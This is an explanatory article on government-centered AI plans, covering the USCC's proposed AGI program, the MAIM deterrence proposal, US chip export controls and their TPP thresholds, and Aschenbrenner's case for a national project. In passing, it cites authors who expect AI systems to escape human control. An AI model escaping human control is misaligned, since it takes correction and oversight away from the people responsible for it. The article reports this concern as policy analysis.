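# Government-centered AI plans from national security think tanks and former officials

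## Government-centered AI plans and the ties of their authors

Government-centered AI plans are proposals in which states, rather than companies, researchers or the public, take the decisive actions on advanced artificial intelligence. Commissions, think tanks and former officials, most of them American, have published such plans since 2021. Three ideas recur in them. One is to restrict exports of the specialized chips that train and run AI. Another is a national project, a program that a government funds and directs to build the most advanced systems, in its own laboratories or through contractors. The newest is deterrence, in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it.

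These plans can differ sharply. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 and which reports to it every year, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. The request is the first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024), and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rejected that project by name. They argued that China would act to prevent an American monopoly, and proposed relying instead on the threat of sabotage, which they named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which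 published its final report in March 2021.

The two groups disagree about whether the United States should race for a monopoly, but they agree on the more basic point that governments have to act. Both also have links to the American security establishment, the USCC by law and MAIM through Schmidt's earlier post. Do such links predict that an author will put the state at the center, and if so, are they the reason? Answering these questions wouldn't settle whether the plans are any good, because a plan can be right even if its authors' ties made it predictable.

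### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all of them, and Hendrycks and colleagues define it in almost the same words. The USCC set a higher bar for AGI than most writers do. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." This definition effectively describes superintelligence, which is probably why Hendrycks and colleagues call the commission's proposal a project to build superintelligence, though the recommendation does not use that word.

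An executive order that President Donald Trump signed on September 29, 2026, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence and other non-statutory documents. His science adviser had 60 days to submit language for a federal definition, according to *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS. A White House document about "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern ordinary software, whereas the plans from 2024 and 2025 use the phrase in its older, much narrower sense. In *'Super Intelligence'*, Croxton (2026) compared the president's label with the phrase's original meaning.

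A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A think tank is an organization, usually a nonprofit, that does policy research and tries to bring it to officials' attention. One example is the Council on Foreign Relations, where Vinh Nguyen set out priorities for a new White House AI task force in October 2026 (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Congress created the USCC and the NSCAI by statute and required them to write their reports, so neither is a think tank.

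### Three questions to put to a plan

An AI plan is more government-centered the more it relies on states to build the systems and enforce the limits, and the more it treats states' actions as the main threat. Nearly every plan mentions governments somewhere, so a mention alone is weak evidence that a plan is government-centered.

| Kind of plan | Who builds the systems? | Who enforces the limits? | Whose actions are the main threat? |
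|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Companies | The exporting government, through licenses and penalties | A rival state's, in practice China's |
| National project | Companies or laboratories under government funding and direction | The government that runs the project | A rival state's, if it reaches AGI first |
| Deterrence (MAIM) | Companies or states | Rival states, through espionage and sabotage | Those of any state that makes a bid for dominance |

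Under the USCC proposal, private firms would still do most of the engineering, since the commission asked for multiyear contracting authority to pay "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies." The government would set the goal, provide the money and give the project priority for supplies. Under MAIM, it hardly matters who builds the AI, because a rival could sabotage a company's data center as easily as a ministry's. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" of their own.

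The threat column also simplifies the documents. Hendrycks and colleagues name three dangers: rival states, terrorists, and AI systems that escape human control. They propose sabotage as the answer to rival states. To counter terrorists, they want states to track AI chips and stop smuggling, so their deterrence plan includes a version of export controls. The USCC asked for stronger export-control enforcement in the same list as its national project. One document can therefore contain more than one of the three kinds of idea.

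Of the three questions, the one about enforcement matters most. Under export controls, companies still do the building, but a government decides who may buy, and that is enough to make the state the decisive actor. In 2026, by contrast, the frontier developers both built the systems and chose when to release them. A commentary that year in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defense and strategy, likened the heads of these companies to a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons, except that the company heads were not elected.

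People outside the defense establishment can also conclude that governments must step in, which complicates any claim about how defense ties affect an author's views. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four possible futures: a US national project, a standoff under threat of sabotage, a light-touch world in which companies carry on much as now, and an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI development. They favor the halt, which is government-centered by the definition above because governments would have to monitor chips and enforce the ban. They worry most about AI itself, which they expect to escape human control, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that began with technical work on AI safety.

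### Four kinds of tie

A tie is a documented link between an author or publisher and the defense and policy establishment. Shared opinions and attendance at the same conferences do not count.

An author has a career tie if they have held a post in that establishment. Robert Work, who signed the *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* of the NSCAI report with Schmidt, had been deputy secretary of defense. A funding tie exists where the establishment provides money, as when the Defense Department pays for research centers operated by the RAND Corporation, a California think tank. A commission tie exists where a public body orders and pays for a particular piece of work. Membership of a body with "commission" in its name does not count as one. The USCC lists "contracted research" among its activities on the page for its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), and an outside group that writes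 such a study has a commission tie to the USCC.

The last kind of tie is an official mandate, in which a law or order sets the authors' subject. *The Final Report* quotes the NSCAI's instruction to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States." The USCC must report on the national security implications of trade with China and recommend legislative and administrative action where appropriate.

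One person can have several ties, and members of the same body can have different ones. Every NSCAI commissioner worked under the mandate, but few had a career like Work's. Doubleday (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI approves final report*, described the membership as largely technology executives. The 15 names in the NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* include Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Safra Catz of Oracle. If the report puts the state at the center, long military careers can't fully explain why.

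### Predicting a plan and causing it

An author's tie predicts a plan if knowing about the tie helps someone guess whether the plan is government-centered. Testing this requires a comparison group. If nine in ten plans by former defense officials were government-centered, and so were nine in ten plans by everyone else (the numbers are invented), knowing that an author used to work at the Pentagon would not improve the guess.

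A tie causes a plan if the same author would have written something different without the tie. That is a much stronger claim, and nobody can observe what the author would have written otherwise.

When a tie to an institution predicts someone's views without causing them, the usual reason is selection, meaning that people who already held those views joined the institution. People who worry about China can seek jobs that deal with it, and those who fill the jobs can pick candidates whose opinions suit them. The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce selected the NSCAI's members. They could therefore have chosen people who shared their views, though this doesn't show that they did. Robin Cleveland, who chaired the USCC in 2024, used her *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024) to thank Senator Mitch McConnell,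 who hired her in 1984 and appointed her to the commission in 2009. The commission may have shaped her views on China, or McConnell, who had known her for 25 years, may have appointed her because of views she already held. To tell which, one would need to know what she thought before she joined, and ideally what similar people who never joined thought.

Mandates are a special case because they can shape a document without changing anyone's mind. The USCC exists to advise Congress, so its recommendations mostly take the form "Congress establish" or "Congress consider". A commissioner who privately believed that companies should handle AI safety among themselves would have found it hard to express that view in this form. The mandate's effect on the text is therefore not evidence of what the authors would have proposed when writing for themselves.

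If funding causes government-centered plans, new funders would bring different plans. But if the ties reflect the selection of people who already hold the view, new funders would mostly change who publishes the plans, since those people would find another place to publish.

### The main documents, 2021 to 2026

- March 2021: the NSCAI approves its final report to Congress and the president.
- October 2022 and October 2023: the US Commerce Department issues, then tightens, broad limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China.
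- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes the essays *Situational Awareness*, one of the sources for the national-project scenario in Barnett and Scher.
- November 2024: the USCC recommends its program to acquire AGI.
- March 2025: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose MAIM.
- May 2025: Barnett and Scher publish their four scenarios and argue for a halt.
- November 2025: the commission opens the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) with a call for a single economic statecraft agency, in response to Chinese evasion of export controls and sanctions.
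- September 2026: Trump signs his "Super Intelligence" order, and the White House announces an accord with AI companies on the same day, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported. The accord is voluntary.
- October 2026: the White House launches the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Daws described, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton.
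- November 2026: the Commerce Department issues a rule against remote access to Nvidia chips through data centers in third countries, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). The USCC publishes its next annual report on November 18. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese, gives its main AI proposals as security reviews for certain uses of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and a new condition on chip exports to China. Members of both parties push for stricter chip controls in the year-end defense bill, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recorded.
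- December 2026: the Force meets the companies that signed the accord. They aim to have an independent oversight committee sitting by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report.

### A mostly American literature

Almost everything on that list, and most of the commentary on it, comes from the United States. The rival state is nearly always China, and most of the guesses about what China would do come from Americans. This is a weakness for MAIM, because deterrence depends on how Beijing interprets a threat.

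Chinese writers also see the authors differently. The USCC sent a delegation to China in July 2026, its first in seven years, and the commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, complained of a cold reception. In *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site 观察者网, Denis Simon, an analyst who has long studied Chinese technology, said Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder. This is his reading and not an official statement. Xu and Yang's *US report on China slammed* (2024), in the state newspaper China Daily, cited experts who thought the 2024 report made Washington look weak and defensive. Both outlets have closer government ties than most American think tanks do.

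Other countries mostly appear as places where events affect the plan. The UA.News account describes Malaysia as a site of data centers through which Chinese companies reached Nvidia chips, but doesn't cover what Malaysia's government wants from AI. The IANS report raises the concern that governments elsewhere depend on American AI platforms and may reconsider doing so, a worry American authors seldom have reason to feel. The four kinds of tie also suit the American system, in which people move between government office, think tanks and companies and leave a public record. Readers would learn far less from the same test in a one-party state, where an author's distance from the government is much harder to document.

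## Chip export controls, from the 2021 commission report to the rules of 2026

Export controls are legal limits on selling or supplying goods to named countries or buyers. In AI policy, the goods are advanced chips and the machines that make them. The US government had long used such limits to keep weapons technology from its rivals. In its March 2021 report, the NSCAI made an early official case for using them to protect an American lead in AI as a whole, and much of what it proposed for chips became policy within two years.

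### What the NSCAI asked for

The commissioners read their national security mandate broadly. Schmidt and Work called for a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government, and a civilian reserve of people with technical skills. They wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They also proposed $40 billion to expand federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion in federal investment and incentives for chip factories. They called the research money a down payment and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

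The factory money was meant to reduce US dependence on foreign chips. The United States no longer made the most sophisticated chips, and Schmidt and Work pointed out that most of the world's supply came from one plant 110 miles across the water from China. The NSCAI therefore wanted the country to revive domestic production and stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in microelectronics. A generation is one step in manufacturing technology and takes the industry two or three years, so the goal implied a lead of roughly four to six years.

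The commission wanted the United States to keep its lead both by moving faster and by slowing China down. It recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" toward licenses for advanced chipmaking tools bound for China, according to a Reuters report relayed in Silicon UK's *US To Squeeze Chip Choke Points To Thwart China Ambitions*. The same account describes the two-generation gap as a long-standing practice of American regulators, which the commission wanted to make formal policy. But the commissioners didn't think denial would be enough, and in NSCAI's *Technology Protection Blueprint for Action* they asked the president to order that technology controls "will not supplant investment and innovation."

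Congress later provided $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing through the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022. It is hard to judge how much credit the commission deserves, since Silicon UK noted at the time that the commission's proposed $35 billion overlapped with $37 billion in other chip-industry measures.

### The chokepoint argument

Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, had meanwhile explained in detail why chips were the best target for controls. Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and skilled people can move. Chips are physical objects, and making the best ones requires tools that hardly anyone can build.

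A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that so few firms or countries can perform that they can deny it to others. Chipmaking has several:

- Design software comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. The first two are American, and the third does much of this work in the United States.
- ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip.
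- American and Japanese companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron dominate most of the other advanced tools.
- TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading chips. Samsung in South Korea is one of its very few competitors.
- High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Governments friendly to Washington have jurisdiction over every company on that list. If they act together, they can stop a rival from buying advanced chips and the machines to make its own. The machine controls matter more in the long run, because a ban on finished chips alone would work only until the rival's factories caught up.

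CSET's analysts then argued that a country without the best chips can still train large models, but it must either use more of the older chips, which cost more to run and draw more power for the same work, or wait longer for each training run to finish. Either way, it gets fewer attempts at building a better model. They were thus arguing that export controls would delay Chinese AI and make it more expensive, which is a more modest claim than the talk of "cutting off" Chinese AI that often accompanies such controls.

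When CSET made this case, American practice was fairly permissive. CSET's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* explains that the government already required licenses to export particular chip technologies to any Chinese buyer, but approved most applications. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, later urged the government to work with allies on tighter controls over chipmaking equipment, including its component parts. It also recommended funding research on the same chokepoints, since a chokepoint is useful only until someone else learns to do that step.

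### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, put the argument into law. According to Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition*, the new rules stopped sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, restricted Americans from helping Chinese companies develop chips, and applied to goods that foreign companies made with American technology.

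Under the rule, a chip needed a license only if it met two thresholds. Its arithmetic speed had to reach 4,800 on a scale explained below, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the second threshold because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and a slow connection leaves each chip idle until data arrives from the others.

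The foreign direct product rule let BIS apply its export controls to a factory in Taiwan. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that American export law can cover a product made entirely outside the United States, with no American parts, that never passes through American territory. The law applies if the manufacturer used certain American software or technology, or equipment designed in the United States. Every leading chip factory uses such tools, so TSMC needs an American license to supply a restricted chip to a Chinese customer, even though neither party is American.

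The equipment rules applied the same principle one step earlier in the supply chain. BIS restricted tools for Chinese factories that made advanced chips, and it barred American citizens and residents from supporting those factories without a license. The ban on support had quick effects because chipmaking tools need constant service from the companies that sell them. The rules didn't change access to ASML's most advanced machines, which Chinese buyers had been unable to get since 2019.

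The 2022 rules also went further than the NSCAI had recommended. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. A limit fixed at 4,800 serves that goal because the gap between what American and Chinese companies can buy grows as the best chips improve each year.

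Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, got around the rule almost immediately. It made the H800, a version of its H100 chip for China with the same peak speed at AI arithmetic but a slower connection. The connection was too slow to meet the rule's second test, so Nvidia could sell the chip freely. BIS later concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability," according to a study of chip controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, reprinted in The Republic of Agora (2025).

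BIS responded on October 17, 2023, with three rules. National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* lists one on chips, one on manufacturing equipment, and one that added companies to the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist. The agency replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, which is a chip's speed score divided by the area of its silicon. The new test stops companies from getting around the limit by selling many small, efficient chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes a "gray zone" for weaker chips, whose sellers must notify the government first. The rules also extended licensing to 43 countries to block resale through intermediaries.

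BIS extended its equipment controls to tools for making certain chips below the 16-nanometer class, apparently to match new Dutch and Japanese restrictions. The agency has said that both years' rules aim to limit China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips.

### Working out whether a chip is over the line

The scale that BIS uses is called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is:

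TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

In a multiply-accumulate (MAC), the basic step of AI arithmetic, a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. MacTOPS is how many trillions of these steps the chip can do per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations. It also multiplies by bit length, the size of the numbers in bits, because a chip can usually work twice as fast on numbers half as long. This stops a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed in a different format.

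Nvidia's published speeds already count both operations, so the first two terms together equal the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second. However, the speed Nvidia advertises for the H100, 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in the data. BIS counts the speed without skipping, which is half as much, or 1,979, so the H100's score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rules, performs 296 trillion operations per second, so its score is 296 × 8 = 2,368.

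| Chip | Speed on 8-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Above 4,800? | Performance density (TPP per square millimeter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | Yes, 3.3 times the threshold | 19.4 |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | No, about half the threshold | 2.9 |

The density column assumes 814 square millimeters of silicon for both chips. Density matters because the 2023 rules also covered some chips with a TPP under 4,800: those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 fell short of the first TPP threshold by 32 points and the second density threshold by 0.3. Nvidia evidently designed the chip around the rules.

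These numbers also help quantify the chokepoint argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer needs 10,000 H100s for 90 days to train a model. An H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's score, so the developer would need about 67,000 H20s to finish in 90 days, or about 600 days with 10,000 of them. This assumes that both chips run equally close to their peak speed, which they may not.

TPP is a poor guide to some other uses, though. The H20 has slightly faster memory than the H100, and memory speed often limits a chip that is running a finished model for users. The H20 was therefore a good deal better at that work than its TPP score implies. BIS partly addressed this in December 2024 by adding controls on high-bandwidth memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In the same set of changes, it put 140 more names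 on the Entity List and told exporters to presume that any chipmaking tool contained an American chip. According to Mondaq's account of the memory rule, this presumption brought virtually all such equipment in the world within reach of US controls.

### From the diffusion rule to the H200

In January 2025, the Biden administration's last month, BIS issued two more rules. One, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), required chip factories to check who their customers were and to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless they could show otherwise. The rule targeted front companies, which could order chips from TSMC for a banned buyer.

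The other was the AI diffusion rule, the most ambitious control. It required licenses to export advanced chips to almost every country and sorted countries into tiers, with easy access for close allies and limits for most of the rest. It also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model. Under the rule, Washington would have allocated AI computing power for most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

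For the next year and a half, policy moved in both directions. The administration began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let Nvidia sell it in return for a share of the revenue. In November 2025 the USCC proposed that Chinese customers rent advanced chips through the cloud instead of buying them. A seller loses control of a chip when it leaves the country, but a cloud provider can monitor how it is used and switch it off. But customers could still train models while they had access, and the provider would have to notice when a harmless-looking job was something else.

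In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so it also scores 15,832, nearly seven times the H20's score. The 4,800 threshold stayed in the regulations, but the government became willing to license chips above it. Because the H200 belongs to the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the decision moved policy back toward the earlier idea of keeping China a certain distance behind.

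News reports in July 2026 described H200 shipments as minimal, and in November The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) still described them as limited. Beijing had also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips, so the low volume is not clear evidence of American restraint.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

By then, Chinese companies could also get computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia. As American rules tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, well out of proportion to their economies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to the wording of the 2023 rules, which prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but didn't expressly mention data centers that kept the chips and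 sold their computing time to China. Chinese companies therefore seemed able to rent the best chips even though they couldn't lawfully buy them.

The best-known company renting out access to chips was Megaspeed, a Singapore firm with data centers in Malaysia. The Tech Portal reported that it had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years. American officials suspected it of diverting some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Four days later BIS filed a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19.

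The rule's main test is again a TPP figure. A supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The test also covers companies from other countries under American arms embargoes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Several linked data centers count as one. A data center that already has the chips can also need permission before it takes on a large Chinese customer. Data centers that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

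The 12 million TPP limit equals about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) took from TechCrunch. That is low for training a large model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, or about 32 million TPP. A company that only wanted to run models could get around the limit more easily by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected providers, because a training run is much harder to split up that way.

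A second part of the rule requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. American companies' own data centers in those countries are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of trusted status that the rule now requires, and face immediate disruption unless they already hold the other. The rule also formally deletes the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

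The remote access rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had also backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked that power. The bill had passed the House but had not become law when the rule came out. BIS now calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls," and lawyers at National Law Review read its position to mean that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023.

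The rule's authorship was also unusual. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained that Commerce refused to blacklist Megaspeed when four other agencies wanted it to. Export controls make the government the decisive actor, but its departments may disagree about China.

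### Evidence that the controls work

The controls are meant to limit China's computing power and so make its models weaker. The evidence that they have limited computing power is fairly good. In its 2026 report, the USCC found that a significant gap remained and that American restrictions on advanced chips were the main reason, according to UA.News. It also found that Huawei and Cambricon, the leading Chinese designers, still trailed Nvidia, and that China had not solved its problems with logic chips, memory and manufacturing equipment, or with replacing Nvidia's software. The commission has recommended tighter controls for years, so it is not a neutral judge of whether they succeed, but the bottlenecks it lists closely match the chokepoints the policy relies on.

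Figures for Chinese production support the same conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions, and its best chips were faster than Huawei's. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Chinese output has probably grown since.

Leakage is the largest uncertainty. In a 2025 study for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments to learn more about smuggling. Renting chips remotely is easier to estimate because much of it was done openly. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing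 power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites these figures from Nikkei Asia.

If that estimate is right, Chinese companies were renting one unit of computing power abroad for every three inside China. Losing all of it would hurt them seriously. The estimate would also mean that the controls of 2022 and 2023 failed to cover a large part of the computing power they were meant to restrict. Singh also cites a post on X in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group built their latest models with Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China. Even if he is right, the companies could have either smuggled the chips or rented them, and each would require a different remedy.

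The link between less computing power and weaker Chinese models is harder to establish. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Supporters of controls can point out that a lag remains, and critics that it is only seven months after more than three years of controls. Neither side can show what the gap would have been without the controls, because they applied to every Chinese developer at once and left no comparison group.

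Statements from Chinese developers provide a little evidence about the controls' effect. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy. But DeepSeek built its 2024 model on H800s, which the first version of the rules allowed, so its success is weak evidence about what the later, tighter rules can do. The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but it is unclear by how much. A delay of a few months and one of two years would both fit what has happened so far.

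### What the delay is worth, and what it costs

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026 by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, argues roughly that even a modest delay could be valuable if it comes at the right time. Saif Khan had helped develop the chokepoint argument at CSET before he served in the Biden administration. He and his coauthors worry that AI systems that automate AI research could make progress much faster with little warning. They want the United States to extend its lead over China because a larger lead gives it more time to manage the risks and gives American negotiators more leverage in talks about limits.

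This makes the lead a means to an end, and a country that used its extra year to race ahead would be no safer. The Institute's other proposals are therefore part of the argument, since they include technology for verifying agreements between governments that don't trust each other, and preparations for cooperation abroad. Fist and colleagues say any measure they recommend should have few downsides if the feared risks never appear, and should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. They stress preparation because they aren't certain that slowing AI research would do more good than harm.

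The oldest objection to export controls is that denying China foreign technology pushes it to develop its own, which erodes the leverage the controls depend on. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* makes this case for chipmaking equipment. It argues that Chinese chipmakers now see American suppliers as unreliable and are replacing their tools with ones from Chinese or third-country companies. American toolmakers therefore lose revenue in the world's largest market for such equipment, including some of the money that funded the research behind their lead.

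The main reply, also from CSIS, is *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which argues that China set out to eliminate its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment long before the United States expanded its controls. Beijing created a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014. If China was going to replace American tools anyway, selling them for longer would have helped it build factories in the meantime. Both reports could be partly right, because a plan can exist for years before fear of being cut off persuades private companies to take part. The first report shows that substitution sped up after the controls, but not how far it would have gone without them.

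Much of this dispute depends on when the most dangerous or valuable AI systems arrive, so people who agree on the facts about Chinese factories can still support different policies. Someone who expects these systems within a few years will accept a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s in exchange for a lead now. Anyone who thinks they are decades away should worry far more about losing the chokepoint, because by then China may have its own chipmaking machines, leaving the United States with nothing to withhold.

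Export controls have cost some American firms more than others. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the government restricted the H20 chip, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use. It has also lobbied against limits on remote access, arguing that they would backfire on the United States. Yet its revenue had more than doubled in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, with the 2022 and 2023 rules in force, because other customers wanted every chip it could supply. Chip toolmakers don't have that kind of demand outside China, so the damage to them from losing the Chinese market is closer to what critics describe.

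Some of that loss goes to competitors in allied countries, which is why Washington keeps pressing their governments to match its rules. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* (2025) found that allies often lack equivalents of the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule but could generally impose some controls of their own, so their reluctance is at least partly political. *Export Control Loopholes*, testimony from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, describes large remaining gaps in the equipment controls. A Senate bill listed in Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits. Such coercion gives those countries a reason to find suppliers beyond Washington's reach.

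Chip rules cannot stop the spread of open-weight models, because people can download them without any goods crossing a border. Chinese companies have released many of their best models in this form. Limits on chips can slow the training of the next model and make it expensive to serve one to millions of users, but they do nothing about copies that already exist. The diffusion rule wouldn't have helped either, because its control on weights exempted published models. According to Singh, a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there fear Washington will ban their open models. A ban could keep Chinese models out of American offices, but it would not stop a hostile group from running one on chips it already owns.

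## Calls since 2024 for a government project to build AGI

Since 2024, some writers have called for a national project to build AGI, in which the US government would decide how fast to build advanced AI and how well to guard it. Export controls may slow a rival, but they leave those decisions to American companies.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, the essays he published in June 2024. His argument for a state-run project comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

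1. AGI is plausible by 2027, and superintelligence could follow within a year or so.
2. The companies building it can't protect their work from Chinese spies.
3. The first country to get superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage.
4. The US government therefore has to take charge of the work before it's finished.

The first premise extends the trend in "effective compute," Aschenbrenner's measure of progress, which multiplies the computing power used to train a model by the gains from better algorithms. He estimated that each factor was growing about threefold a year, or about tenfold combined. By the end of 2027, that would give developers something like 100,000 times the effective compute behind GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when he wrote. An increase of about that size had separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a bright high-school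 student. He then supposed that AI systems would take over AI research, and that millions of copies working around the clock might fit a decade of progress into a year.

He worried that a spy could copy a model's weights and have the finished system, or learn the algorithmic ideas behind it and let China train its own. He thought protecting the ideas was more urgent, because researchers were already discovering the important ones and their employers guarded them about as well as an ordinary startup would.

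To support the third premise, he cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of a few decades destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost very few of its own soldiers. If superintelligence compressed decades of military research into a few years, a country only a year or two behind in AI could end up as outmatched as Iraq.

Aschenbrenner expected the government to step in by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone had planned for it, and he pictured a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He also thought the government should step in, because he didn't trust a startup to manage superintelligence. He wanted a comfortable lead over China partly so that the project could slow down when safety work required it. Fist and colleagues later made a similar argument for chip controls.

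The argument works only if a government-run project is the only way to fix the security problem, but the state could also require better security by law or help companies provide it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation set out five levels of protection for models. They thought a company would need help from the national security community to reach the highest level, which is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. The government could provide that help without running the laboratory.

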